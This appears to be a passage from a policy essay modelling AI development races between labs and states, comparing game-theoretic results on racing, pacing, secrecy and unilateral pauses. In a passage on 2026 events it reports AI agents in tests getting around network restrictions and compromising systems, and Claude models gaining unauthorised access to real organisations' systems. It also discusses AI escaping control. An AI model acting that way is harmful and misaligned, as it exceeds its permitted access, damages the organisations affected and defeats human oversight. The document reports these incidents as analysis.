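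The causes multiply each other. The prize adds only 2.5% to a lab's loss from a month's delay, but a lab that counts a third of its hazard needs three times as much safety to make up for that loss, so 2.5% becomes 7.5%. The fraction of the racing due to the prize therefore has no single value, and 91% is the figure that attributes the most to it. In this scenario, either remedy would work well by itself, but making speed commercially worthless would work better.

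That ranking depends on how dangerous the takeoff is. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A racing lab then demands 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's threshold, and a common rule would lower the risk by 21 points, to about 4%. The contest accounts for 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if he removes it second, an average of 44%. In this case, counting all the hazard slows the labs more than removing the prize does, cutting their research share to 3.1%, compared with 5.2% when the prize is removed.

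### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured these inputs. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which chose the figures for illustration and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then picks the value of κ that makes this the equilibrium. The model can therefore be used to calculate how strong the commercial reward must be to explain a given racing speed, but not to predict that speed.

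If the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a research share of 50% an equilibrium. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so each month of exposure is more dangerous and labs have more reason to hurry through. In a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals spend 50% would do better either by slowing almost to a stop or by going as fast as it can. If Gan instead keeps κ at 0.075 and lets the labs choose their research share, they put everything except the safety share into research. Racing therefore gets worse in a short takeoff, even though the model can't be fitted to a 50% share.

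The calibration also breaks down when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because labs would then race even without a prize for speed. At a 10% chance, a month's delay saves only 0.63% of hazard at the racing speed. That is less than the 0.75% labs already require because of impatience and uncounted harm, so they would go beyond 50% anyway. This case matters because surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites, give median risks of 5 to 10%. Those figures are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the model's. Still, a lab whose leaders privately put the risk at 5% would race without a prize, and changing how the market rewards a lead would do little to slow it.

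This argument also depends on safety research being productive. If the labs learned nothing in the extra months, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to risk, and even labs setting a common rule would not choose it.

Two further simplifications could shift the model's results in either direction. Labs choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they cannot move fast early and slow down near the end, when three quarters of the hazard arrives. They also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff.

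Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, model two firms that earn profits as they go and decide when to stop for good. In their model, the danger depends on the more advanced firm. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 5% but carries a 2% chance of ending them. The firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the monthly risk exceeds 5%, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. The prisoner's dilemma has then become something like a stag hunt. On this account, labs that now race whatever their rivals do could become willing to stop together as the danger grows relative to the profits.

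### Does it get worse with more labs?

In Gan's baseline, a lab that wants a slower field still races. A racing lab demands 5.0% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Research shares rise from 11% to 50% to 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. With more rivals, a lab can take the prize from more competitors, and it counts a smaller fraction of the hazard. A single lab would face neither problem and would choose the same speed as the common rule, although many people would object to one company having the technology to itself.

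*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed industry-wide pool of resources, more of it goes into speed.

They also find a critical number of firms, above which every firm races even though it expects the arrival of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks) to leave it worse off. A small example shows how this can be rational. Say that AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which every firm loses 100, and that otherwise the winner gains 100. A firm that stays out while others race has an expected payoff of −60. If it joins, with a one in four chance of winning and no effect on the danger, its expected payoff is −60 + 0.4 × 0.25 × 100 = −50. It would much prefer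 that nobody raced, but if others are racing, it does better by joining. Dziuda gives the same explanation to UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*: a firm suffers in a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

Above the critical number, then, a company can lobby for rules that would slow it down while spending billions to go faster, without contradicting itself, as Bueno de Mesquita himself concludes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the corresponding conditions the "suicide region" and treats racing as the only rational strategy there. That is too strong a description of the present industry because it assumes a large prize for the winner and little for anyone who comes later, whereas several AI companies currently sell similar models to overlapping customers.

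Polborn and two coauthors find that more firms make matters worse, but in Polborn's earlier model, recklessness peaked with two rivals. The results differ because of who bears the added risk. In the earlier model, the risk depends only on the lab with the loosest restrictions, so if that lab loosens them further, it faces the whole increase in risk, however many rivals it has.

In one version of Gan's model, each lab brings its own fixed hazard, so adding a lab no longer shrinks the fraction that the others count. With his baseline prize, the threshold is then 7.5% for two labs, 8.25% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond the third, each additional lab makes the others slightly more willing to slow down. Total risk still rises with each lab from one to five, since more labs might fail. Merging two labs would therefore probably reduce the danger by removing one source of accidents,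 but its effect on how hard the others race could be small.

How decisive a lead is may matter more than the number of labs. In Gan's baseline, halving κ, which measures that decisiveness, cuts the racing labs' research share from 50% to 8% and the risk to 49%. Polborn proves that in his model, if a small technological advantage is decisive enough, all the rivals drop every restriction, even when the prize is trivial compared with what they would lose in a catastrophe.

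### An older model, and a puzzle about information

The race model that Bova and colleagues restated first appeared in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote the paper at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, when no company was close to building the kind of AI it describes. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and disaster follows with probability 1 − *s*, using the winner's *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

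In the model, risk is lower when skill matters more than corner-cutting and when the teams dislike each other less. More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

The surprising finding concerns what teams know about each other. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, so that the luckiest draw of capability is worth twice as much as abandoning all precautions. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

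- 0% if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own;
- 33% if each knows only its own;
- 42% if both know both.

A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for all situations, and caution turns out to be the best bet. Once the teams can see each other, a leader who is far ahead can afford to be careful, but two teams that find themselves almost level will cut safety to the bone. With these values the second effect is larger. (When both enmity and the importance of skill are low, full information can be safer than private information.)

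If this result applied to real labs, publishing benchmark scores would be dangerous. Later work suggests that it depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the higher score is certain to win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, so that the team or country that is behind sometimes wins. They find that the race is safer when rivals can see each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except where small leads usually decide the outcome. Not knowing a rival's progress can also make people race when the rival is not close to succeeding. The paper recalls that Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

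By this reasoning, openness about capabilities should help while a few months' lead brings only a modest advantage, the situation Gan's κ describes. Openness could become harmful if self-improving AI makes a lead of a few weeks decisive. Labs that can see they are nearly tied would then have the strongest reason to cut corners, when doing so would be most dangerous.

### Contracts and investors

The models treat commercial pressure as a prize at the end of the race, but real labs also have bills to pay before then. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years, and the company was preparing to go public. Other people's money also depends on the boom, with roughly 40% of the American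 stock market tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

This capital will not necessarily stop the companies from slowing down, although Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that it will because it is a bet on speed. Chips that a lab has already paid for can serve customers as well as train models, and in Gan's model a lab that does less research has more compute left to sell. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring labs to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers, partly so that they can keep earning money during a slowdown.

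A lab that slows down alone can lose customers when a rival releases a better product. For example, a lab might owe 50 a year under a long compute contract and earn 60. If it slows down alone and loses a quarter of its sales, it earns 45 and cannot pay what it owes. If all the labs slow down together, its customers have nowhere better to go, and it still earns about 60. Long contracts make slowing down alone much riskier without making a joint slowdown much more expensive.

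A company that can pay its debts only by winning has less reason to protect the business it would keep if it lost. Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose fixed commitments halve *B*, the value of that business, while the prize stays the same. Then π rises from one half to two thirds, and the threshold for accepting another month rises from 8.25% to 10.75%. In the baseline, this increase is enough to push research to its 95% limit.

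Joint restraint would still cost shareholders money. Investors have paid for growth, and the prices they paid may reflect the expected release of models that a common rule would delay by years. Amodei holds that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. That is plausible for the labs' positions relative to each other, but less so for the total value of an industry whose share prices are based on expectations of rapid progress.

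### "Better us than them"

A lab's leaders may think that somebody is going to build very powerful AI, and that the world will be safer if their lab builds it first. Money is also a motive, but for some people it is probably not the main one.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic's founders started from a related idea. They thought a careful company could make the total risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist, by publishing safety techniques and showing others that responsible practices benefit the companies that adopt them. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also says that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, that being ahead accelerates the whole field, and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In practice, a company acting on these beliefs would move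 at much the same speed as one rushing to build safe AI first.

In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), LessWrong user RogerDearnaley illustrated the safer-hands argument with numbers. A lab might think that things have an 80% chance of going well if it develops powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then look like a bad choice, even though a 20% chance of disaster is appalling.

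How bad a bet racing is depends on the lab's chance of finishing first. By the lab's own estimates, the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it finishes first and 60% if a rival does. If it stops, the chance is therefore 60%. If it races against two equal rivals, it finishes first a third of the time, so the chance is 0.8/3 + 0.6 × 2/3, or about 67%. Racing gains about 7 points, rather than the 20 it would gain if the lab were certain to win. If an extra competitor makes the others hurry, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than 7 points whichever lab wins, then racing does more harm than good even by the lab's own estimates. Amodei's admission that leading accelerates the field is therefore a serious problem for the argument for racing.

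The same lab may still want everybody to slow down. If a joint slowdown would give a 90% chance of a good outcome and racing ahead alone would give 80%, the lab would rather slow down, and needs only to trust that the others will too. If a joint slowdown would give 75%, the lab still prefers it to the 67% it gets when everyone races, but would do better by racing while the others slow down. A lab's belief that it is safer than the others can therefore turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, even without a commercial prize.

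Another commenter, Afterimage, guessed that Amodei puts the risk below 1% if Anthropic gets there first. I found no good evidence for this, but a leader who believed it would have reason to reject even a joint slowdown that raised everyone's chances to 90%, unless his own lab could keep its lead. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing, says the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with 99% confidence.

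The main objection is that every lab can believe it is the safest. Three labs may each assign themselves 80% and the others 60%, but they cannot all be right. If the true figure is 60% whoever wins, each of them races for a 7-point gain that does not exist, and together they give up the 15 or 30 points that a joint slowdown would bring. Labs can make this mistake sincerely. People tend to join the lab they consider most responsible, so a lab's staff will mostly agree that theirs is the careful one, and they hear more about their own precautions than about anyone else's.

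The belief may still be true in some cases, since labs differ and one may be safer than the others. Anthropic has sometimes accepted a disadvantage for the sake of caution, most recently the six-week delay. But events in 2026 suggest that the differences are smaller than 20 points. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the OpenAI incident as the failure of one company. If the gap between the best lab and the others is 5 points, a one in three chance of leading is worth less than 2 points, and a slight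 increase in haste across the industry would cancel that benefit.

Governments also use this argument, with China or the United States as the careless rival. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes this national version, in which "we" must build powerful AI because "they" otherwise will. The gap could be wider between countries than between two American companies, because people who fear an authoritarian victory object to what such a state would do even with AI that works perfectly. But that fear is a reason to race only if the winner can control what it builds. Someone who thinks hurried development would probably end in loss of control, whichever country does it, should put both figures low and close together, which makes coming first worth very little.

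## When can rival labs hold back together without a government?

Two labs that care only about profit can hold back together without being forced to, if racing is dangerous enough and each can see what the other is doing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out how dangerous racing has to be. Each lab in their model can speed up, slow down, pause or resume at any moment in response to the other, whereas in their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, a lab that stopped could never start again.

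Each lab picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race at full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for how far alignment research and public institutions have come, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable lab is at or below the threshold. Above it, both labs face a hazard that may grow as the leader gets further above the threshold, and a disaster ends both labs' profits for good. If the leader pauses, the hazard remains until the threshold catches up, because the overly capable model still exists. Pacing here means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.

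Until a disaster happens, a lab earns profits at the rate

e^(*a* × own capability − *b* × rival's capability)

Here *a* measures how much a lab's own progress raises its profits, and *b* measures how much its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh assume that *a* is larger than *b*. Each lab's profits grow at the rate *a* − *b* when both labs race and at *g*(*a* − *b*) when both pace.

The hazard can change during a race, so the theorem summarises it with a single figure, the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth the same to a lab as it is under the real, changing hazard.

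### How dangerous is dangerous enough?

The main theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs:

- below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), only racing is stable;
- between (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) and (1 − *g*)*a*, racing and pacing are both stable;
- above (1 − *g*)*a*, only pacing is stable.

A plan is stable here if neither lab could gain by departing from it, whatever position the two labs are in.

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that the labs give up by pacing together. Suppose racing would double each lab's profits every year, while pacing at half speed would raise them by 41% a year. Racing is then worth the risk to the labs unless the chance of disaster is at least 29% a year, because a 71% chance of doubling is worth about as much as a certain 41% rise. At a risk of 20% a year, the labs would face no dilemma, because both would prefer racing together to pacing together, and only outsiders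 would object.

This seriously limits what rivals will do without a government. The labs in the model lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that labs which also cared about the harm to society would pace at lower levels of risk, and real lab leaders presumably do care, if only because a disaster could harm them too.

The upper cutoff is the growth that a lab gives up by slowing down while its rival races regardless. Slowing down can still be a good choice for a lab that is ahead, because the leader alone determines the risk. By staying on the threshold, it avoids all danger until the rival catches up. If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, this safe period is worth more than the lost growth, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

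Even above the upper cutoff, the labs have to start holding back in time. Two tied labs slightly above the threshold would both pause under the pacing plan until safety caught up. If they are far above it, the wait is so long and risky that both do better by continuing to race, and under the same plan they do.

### One slowdown, two results

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which makes both racing and pacing stable. One lab is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival has 0.10 and is racing. The labs discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time. (The units are arbitrary.)

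If the leader slows to half speed, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then there is no risk, and the leader's profits stay flat because the gain from its own progress offsets the harm from its rival's. The leader's discounted profits over this safe interval equal 0.1504 times its initial profits. Discounting reduces the value of everything later to 55% of what it would be at the start.

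The total value of slowing down depends on what the rival does once it has caught up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to race too and earns 0.3396 in total. It would have earned 0.3448 by racing from the beginning, so the leader should race against a rival that always races. But if the rival joins it in pacing, the leader earns 0.3699 from the same slowdown.

The middle band is therefore a stag hunt, and profits and the hazard don't determine whether the labs hold back or race. One industry could hold back while another with the same profits and hazard races, because only people in the first expected restraint.

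At least in this example, the leader can try slowing down without much confidence that its rival will join in. Slowing down leaves it 1.5% worse off if the rival keeps racing and 7% better off if the rival joins, so it is worth trying if the leader thinks the chance of the rival joining is above about 17%. In the stag hunt table at the start, where each lab chose only once, a lab needed 75% confidence. The leader risks much less here because it can speed up again.

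This kind of pacing is easiest for labs that are nearly level, because the leader has to give up its lead. With the same figures, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead does better by racing than by waiting for its rival to catch up, even if it is certain that the rival would then pace. A company that thinks the world is safer with it in front has another reason not to wait.

### Why choosing once makes things worse

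The prospects for restraint are worse if each lab has to choose a speed once and keep to it. This example uses the same figures, but with a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever either lab is above the threshold. Two labs, both at the threshold, each commit permanently to pacing or racing. One lab's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab paces | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| Lab races | 0.417 | 0.345 |

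This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both labs end up with 0.345 when they could have had 0.400 by holding back. But a lab gets 0.417 from pulling ahead only if its rival never reacts. A rival that can react will speed up as soon as it sees the lab pull ahead, which leaves the lab with 0.345. The game therefore becomes a stag hunt when the labs can respond to each other.

Being able to respond to each other's choices also helps labs hold back when the risk is higher. Above a hazard of 1, labs that choose only once are in a stag hunt, where both holding back and both racing are equilibria. If the labs can respond, racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium. Below a hazard of 0.5, being able to respond doesn't change the outcome, because both labs prefer the race anyway.

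This is one reason several of the models in the previous section are so pessimistic. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff. A pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again and the others could not respond. The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model and the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model also choose only once.

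Those races differ both in the number of choices and in ending with a prize for the winner. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, keeps the prize and changes only the number of choices. In its model, two countries develop AGI either at a normal pace or at a faster, riskier one. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2, and that a country going at the normal pace has a one in four chance of beating one that accelerates. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm of 1 when AGI arrives. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from a half to three quarters, a gain of 2 before subtracting the harm. Both countries therefore accelerate if they choose only once.

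Suppose instead that the countries choose again every round, with a 10% chance that AGI arrives in each one. Both start at the normal pace, and if either ever accelerates, both accelerate from then on, a strategy game theorists call a *grim trigger*. A country that cheats has a head start for only one round, which is worth a tenth as much as before, or 0.2. The harm of 1 outweighs this gain, so restraint holds, assuming that both paces earn the same in the meantime. The temptation to cheat depends on how likely AGI is to arrive before the other side reacts.

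The threat of later punishment can sustain restraint only if nobody knows which round will be the last. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, each country would accelerate in the last one because no punishment could follow. Expecting that, both would accelerate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Labs that could tell they were months from a decisive breakthrough would face much the same problem.

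Grim triggers also don't extend pacing to lower levels of risk. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat of a permanent race can sustain pacing exactly when each lab does at least as well when all labs pace as when all race. With their profit formula, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before.

People seem more likely to choose unsafe development after a rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move paid more and moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by a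 factor of about 1.8. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. But behaviour did not differ significantly between a maximum setback risk of 60% and one of 90%.

The finding about rivals came from an exploratory analysis, after the preregistered hypotheses failed. The risk was also private, so neither player could ruin the game for both. The experiment gives some support to the idea that rivals match each other's moves, but less to the idea that more danger makes them careful.

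### How long can a lab hide what it has built?

A rival can respond only to what it sees, and labs often use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, *L*, between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the rival doesn't know about the model, and the model brings neither profit nor risk.

A lab that breaks a pacing arrangement can now race unseen for a time *L*. When its rival finds out and starts racing as well, the cheat is already ahead by (1 − *g*)*L*, and it keeps that lead for as long as both race. With the constant hazard of 0.9 from the table, cheating is worth

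0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4*L*)

With no lag this is 0.345, the value of an open race. As the lag grows it approaches 0.417, the value of racing against a rival that never reacts. Secrecy therefore moves the labs back towards the prisoner's dilemma. Pacing is worth 0.400, so the labs will keep to it only if *L* is at most 0.61. By then the cheat's profits would be about 1.8 times what they would be under pacing.

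When the hazard is lower, labs must detect cheating sooner for pacing to hold. At a hazard of 0.6, just inside the middle band, the longest workable lag falls to 0.09, and a profit advantage of about 9% is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any lag, because racing isn't worth the risk even if the rival never notices. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

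A lab can therefore benefit from showing its rivals what it has not yet released. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as the non-profit METR, could help. Their assumption that a hidden model is harmless is doubtful. The security breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 happened during testing, and a model that escapes control could do harm before its release.

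A modest improvement in monitoring could undo an agreement to stop that a large improvement would support, according to *Racing to Ruin*. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each lab suspects that the other will never stop. In one example, each lab thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If news of a stop takes at least 2.3 units of time on average to reach the rival, both can still stop on an agreed date. With somewhat faster news, each would rather keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Once the average delay is below about 0.56 units, a lab can stop first, because a willing rival will see this and follow quickly. If trust between the labs is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, however fast the news travels.

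### Faster safety research and more patience

Faster progress on safety favours pacing, mainly because labs give up less growth by waiting for it. In the worked example, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 halves the cutoffs, from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5. It also lowers the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 0.54, because a racing leader pulls away from the threshold more slowly. The hazard falls proportionally less than the cutoffs and ends up above the upper one, so the labs move from the middle band to the one where only pacing is stable.

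Faster safety research can't always rule out racing as an equilibrium. If the hazard rises slowly enough, and in proportion to how far the leader is above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium no matter how close safety research comes to keeping up with a full-speed race.

A lab's patience matters when the hazard changes over time. The race in the example starts out almost safe and becomes more dangerous, and a patient lab gives more weight to the dangerous part. Cutting the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.12, which is above the upper cutoff. If the hazard is constant, patience changes neither the cutoffs nor the effective hazard. A lab that needs revenue soon to pay for its compute contracts is impatient in this sense, so heavy borrowing by the labs could make voluntary pacing harder even if nobody's view of the danger changed.

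### Two states and a moratorium

Governments that want to restrain each other have the same difficulty, since there is no world government to enforce a deal. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that a race between states for superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quantified the conditions under which this is true in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control and ruins both states. A state that pauses avoids this risk from its own system but is less likely to win.

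Four other quantities determine the choice:

- the capability gap between the two states;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe victory worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, which in the formulas works as luck in who wins.

In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states, where luck plays little part, the formulas imply that both race if losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If it would be between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause. Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the cutoffs to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to help a state win.

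An unequal contest can also lead to what the paper calls "subversion". If the leading state has an 88% chance of winning when both follow the same policy, and the cost is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader is likely enough to win without taking risks, while the laggard has little chance unless it takes them.

Players who fear disaster enough can therefore both hold back, even if they choose only once. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reaches a similar result with simpler payoffs. In its model, a state that builds superintelligence alone either wins or causes doom, and nothing changes if neither state builds it. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a 10% chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, and at a 1% chance if doom is 99 times as bad.

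Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and that one may be closer than people assume because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. The first conclusion follows from the model, but a joint pause there is more like a slow, perfectly safe race than a halt, because one state always ends up winning even when both pause. The evidence for the second conclusion is the open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes since 2023. These show that people are worried, but not how a government would weigh a catastrophe against beating its main rival.

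### Where the assumptions matter most

The most doubtful assumption in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* may be that every lab knows where the safety threshold is. If one lab thinks safety research can handle a capability of 10 and another thinks it can handle 12, the more confident lab will continue past 10 in good faith, and the other will see this as cheating. Under a grim trigger, that one misunderstanding starts a permanent race. The pacing plan in the main theorem is more forgiving, because a lab that goes slightly too far can pause until safety research catches up, and both labs can then resume pacing. Labs that disagree about the threshold would do better with this plan, although a rival could exploit it by claiming an honest mistake.

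Labs also disagree about the hazard. With the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, a lab that puts the effective hazard at 0.4 would race even if its rival put it at 0.9, so new evidence of danger has to persuade the least worried lab.

In the model, safety research moves at a fixed speed and development is free. Real labs could raise the threshold faster by putting the extra time into alignment, but might raise it more slowly if they lacked capable enough AI models to study. They would also save money by training fewer models, which makes pacing somewhat more attractive than the cutoffs suggest.

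In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh argue that their upper limit on how far a race goes holds for any number of firms, as long as every firm sees immediately when another stops. Each firm can then stop knowing that the others will notice and stop too. Doubt about whether others will join is a bigger problem in a larger group, because one lab's refusal can be enough to make the arrangement fail. In the worked example, a leader with one rival needed to be about 17% confident that the rival would join. With the same payoffs but five rivals who all had to join and who decided independently, the leader would need to be about 70% confident in each of them.

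Newcomers are even harder to include. Under the pacing plan, a lab that is behind races until it catches up, then slows down. If the leaders moved at half speed, a developer 6 to 12 months behind would catch up in one to two years, assuming it could keep racing at full speed without copying the leaders' work. The leaders would then need its cooperation too, and later that of the next lab to catch up. To pace for several years, the leaders would need the labs behind them to join before catching up, when those labs have the most to gain from going fast.

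## How much does the field slow when one lab slows alone?

A leading lab can still slow down alone if the labs behind it refuse to join. The field reaches a capability when the first lab does, so a pause by the leader delays the field by the length of the pause or of the leader's lead, whichever is shorter.

Suppose labs A, B and C are on course to reach some dangerous capability in months 12, 15 and 18.

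| Who pauses | Length of pause | First arrival | Delay for the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 months | A, month 13.5 | 1.5 months |
| A | 6 months | B, month 15 | 3 months |
| B | 6 months | A, month 12 | none |
| A and B | 6 months each | A and C, month 18 | 6 months |

B's pause does not delay the capability if A carries on, but it adds three months to the delay if A is pausing too. This gives both labs a respectable excuse for not pausing. B's managers can truthfully say that stopping alone would be pointless, and A's that a six-month pause alone would delay the capability by only three months, even though the labs could delay it by the full six months if both paused.

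Each pause also uses up some of A's lead. After a pause of 1.5 months, A is only 1.5 months ahead of B. It can pause for another 1.5 months, but any pause after that delays only A, unless A has pulled ahead again.

The rule assumes that every arrival date is fixed in advance. At the other extreme, discovery might be random, with three equal labs each having the same small chance of success every month and the first success coming after 12 months on average. In that case, restraint by any lab delays discovery. The average wait would rise to 18 months if one lab left permanently, and by about two weeks if one paused for six weeks. Real progress probably lies somewhere between these extremes, because it depends both on data centres, which are built on a schedule, and on good ideas, which are not. If so, a pause by the second-placed lab would cause some delay, though less than a pause by the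 leader.

### How long are the leads?

Amodei estimates, in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, that American labs are only a few months apart. If so, under the simple rule, one lab that slows alone can delay the field's arrival by roughly a few months at most.

Public data are better for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took these models' scores on one index and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached each score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most of the earlier flagship releases that Raschka lists were two to six months behind when they came out.

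Other measures give similar gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The gap looks longer for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that the top open-weight model performs at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A halt by all the closed labs might therefore give more time to prepare for cyberattacks than the general indexes suggest.

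These comparisons use release dates, and labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A lab that holds its models back longer than its rivals do has a bigger lead than the public scores show.

A rival may need more time to catch up than the number of months it is behind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that its closest rival would need about a year to draw level if the leader stopped. A rival that is six months behind and needs twelve to catch up is moving at half the leader's former speed.

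One reason could be a shortage of chips. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) says the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and thinks this matters more than a lead of a few months in research. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's scenario, nine times the compute makes research three times as fast.

One American lab pausing alone could delay the field by perhaps a few months before another American lab passed it. If all the American labs paused together, they might delay it by about a year before a Chinese lab passed them. A single lab's main obstacle is therefore competition from other American labs, and an argument about China does not settle whether it should pause.

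### Rivals that copy the leader

A follower may also slow down because it has less to copy. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models to *distil*. Distilling means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

In the example with arrivals in months 12, 15 and 18, suppose that each month of A's pause delays B and C by half a month. A six-month pause then moves A's arrival from month 12 to month 18 and B's from month 15 to month 18, so the field loses six months instead of three. If each month of A's pause delays the others by a quarter of a month, B arrives in month 16.5 and the field loses 4.5 months.

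In general, let *P* be the length of the pause, *L* the leader's lead, and *s* the delay that each month of the pause causes for the nearest rival. Then

delay for the field = the smaller of *P* and *L* + *sP*

and the leader can pause for up to *L*/(1 − *s*) before the rival overtakes it. With a lead of three months and *s* at one half, that is six months.

If a leader drags everyone else forward, as Amodei admits, its restraint should also slow the others down.

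A lab can weaken the connection on purpose. In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder for Chinese companies, which have started to fall behind as a result. Making distillation harder lengthens the lead but lowers *s*. If it lengthened the lead over a rival from three months to five and cut *s* from one half to zero, the longest pause the leader could take without losing its place would fall from six months to five.

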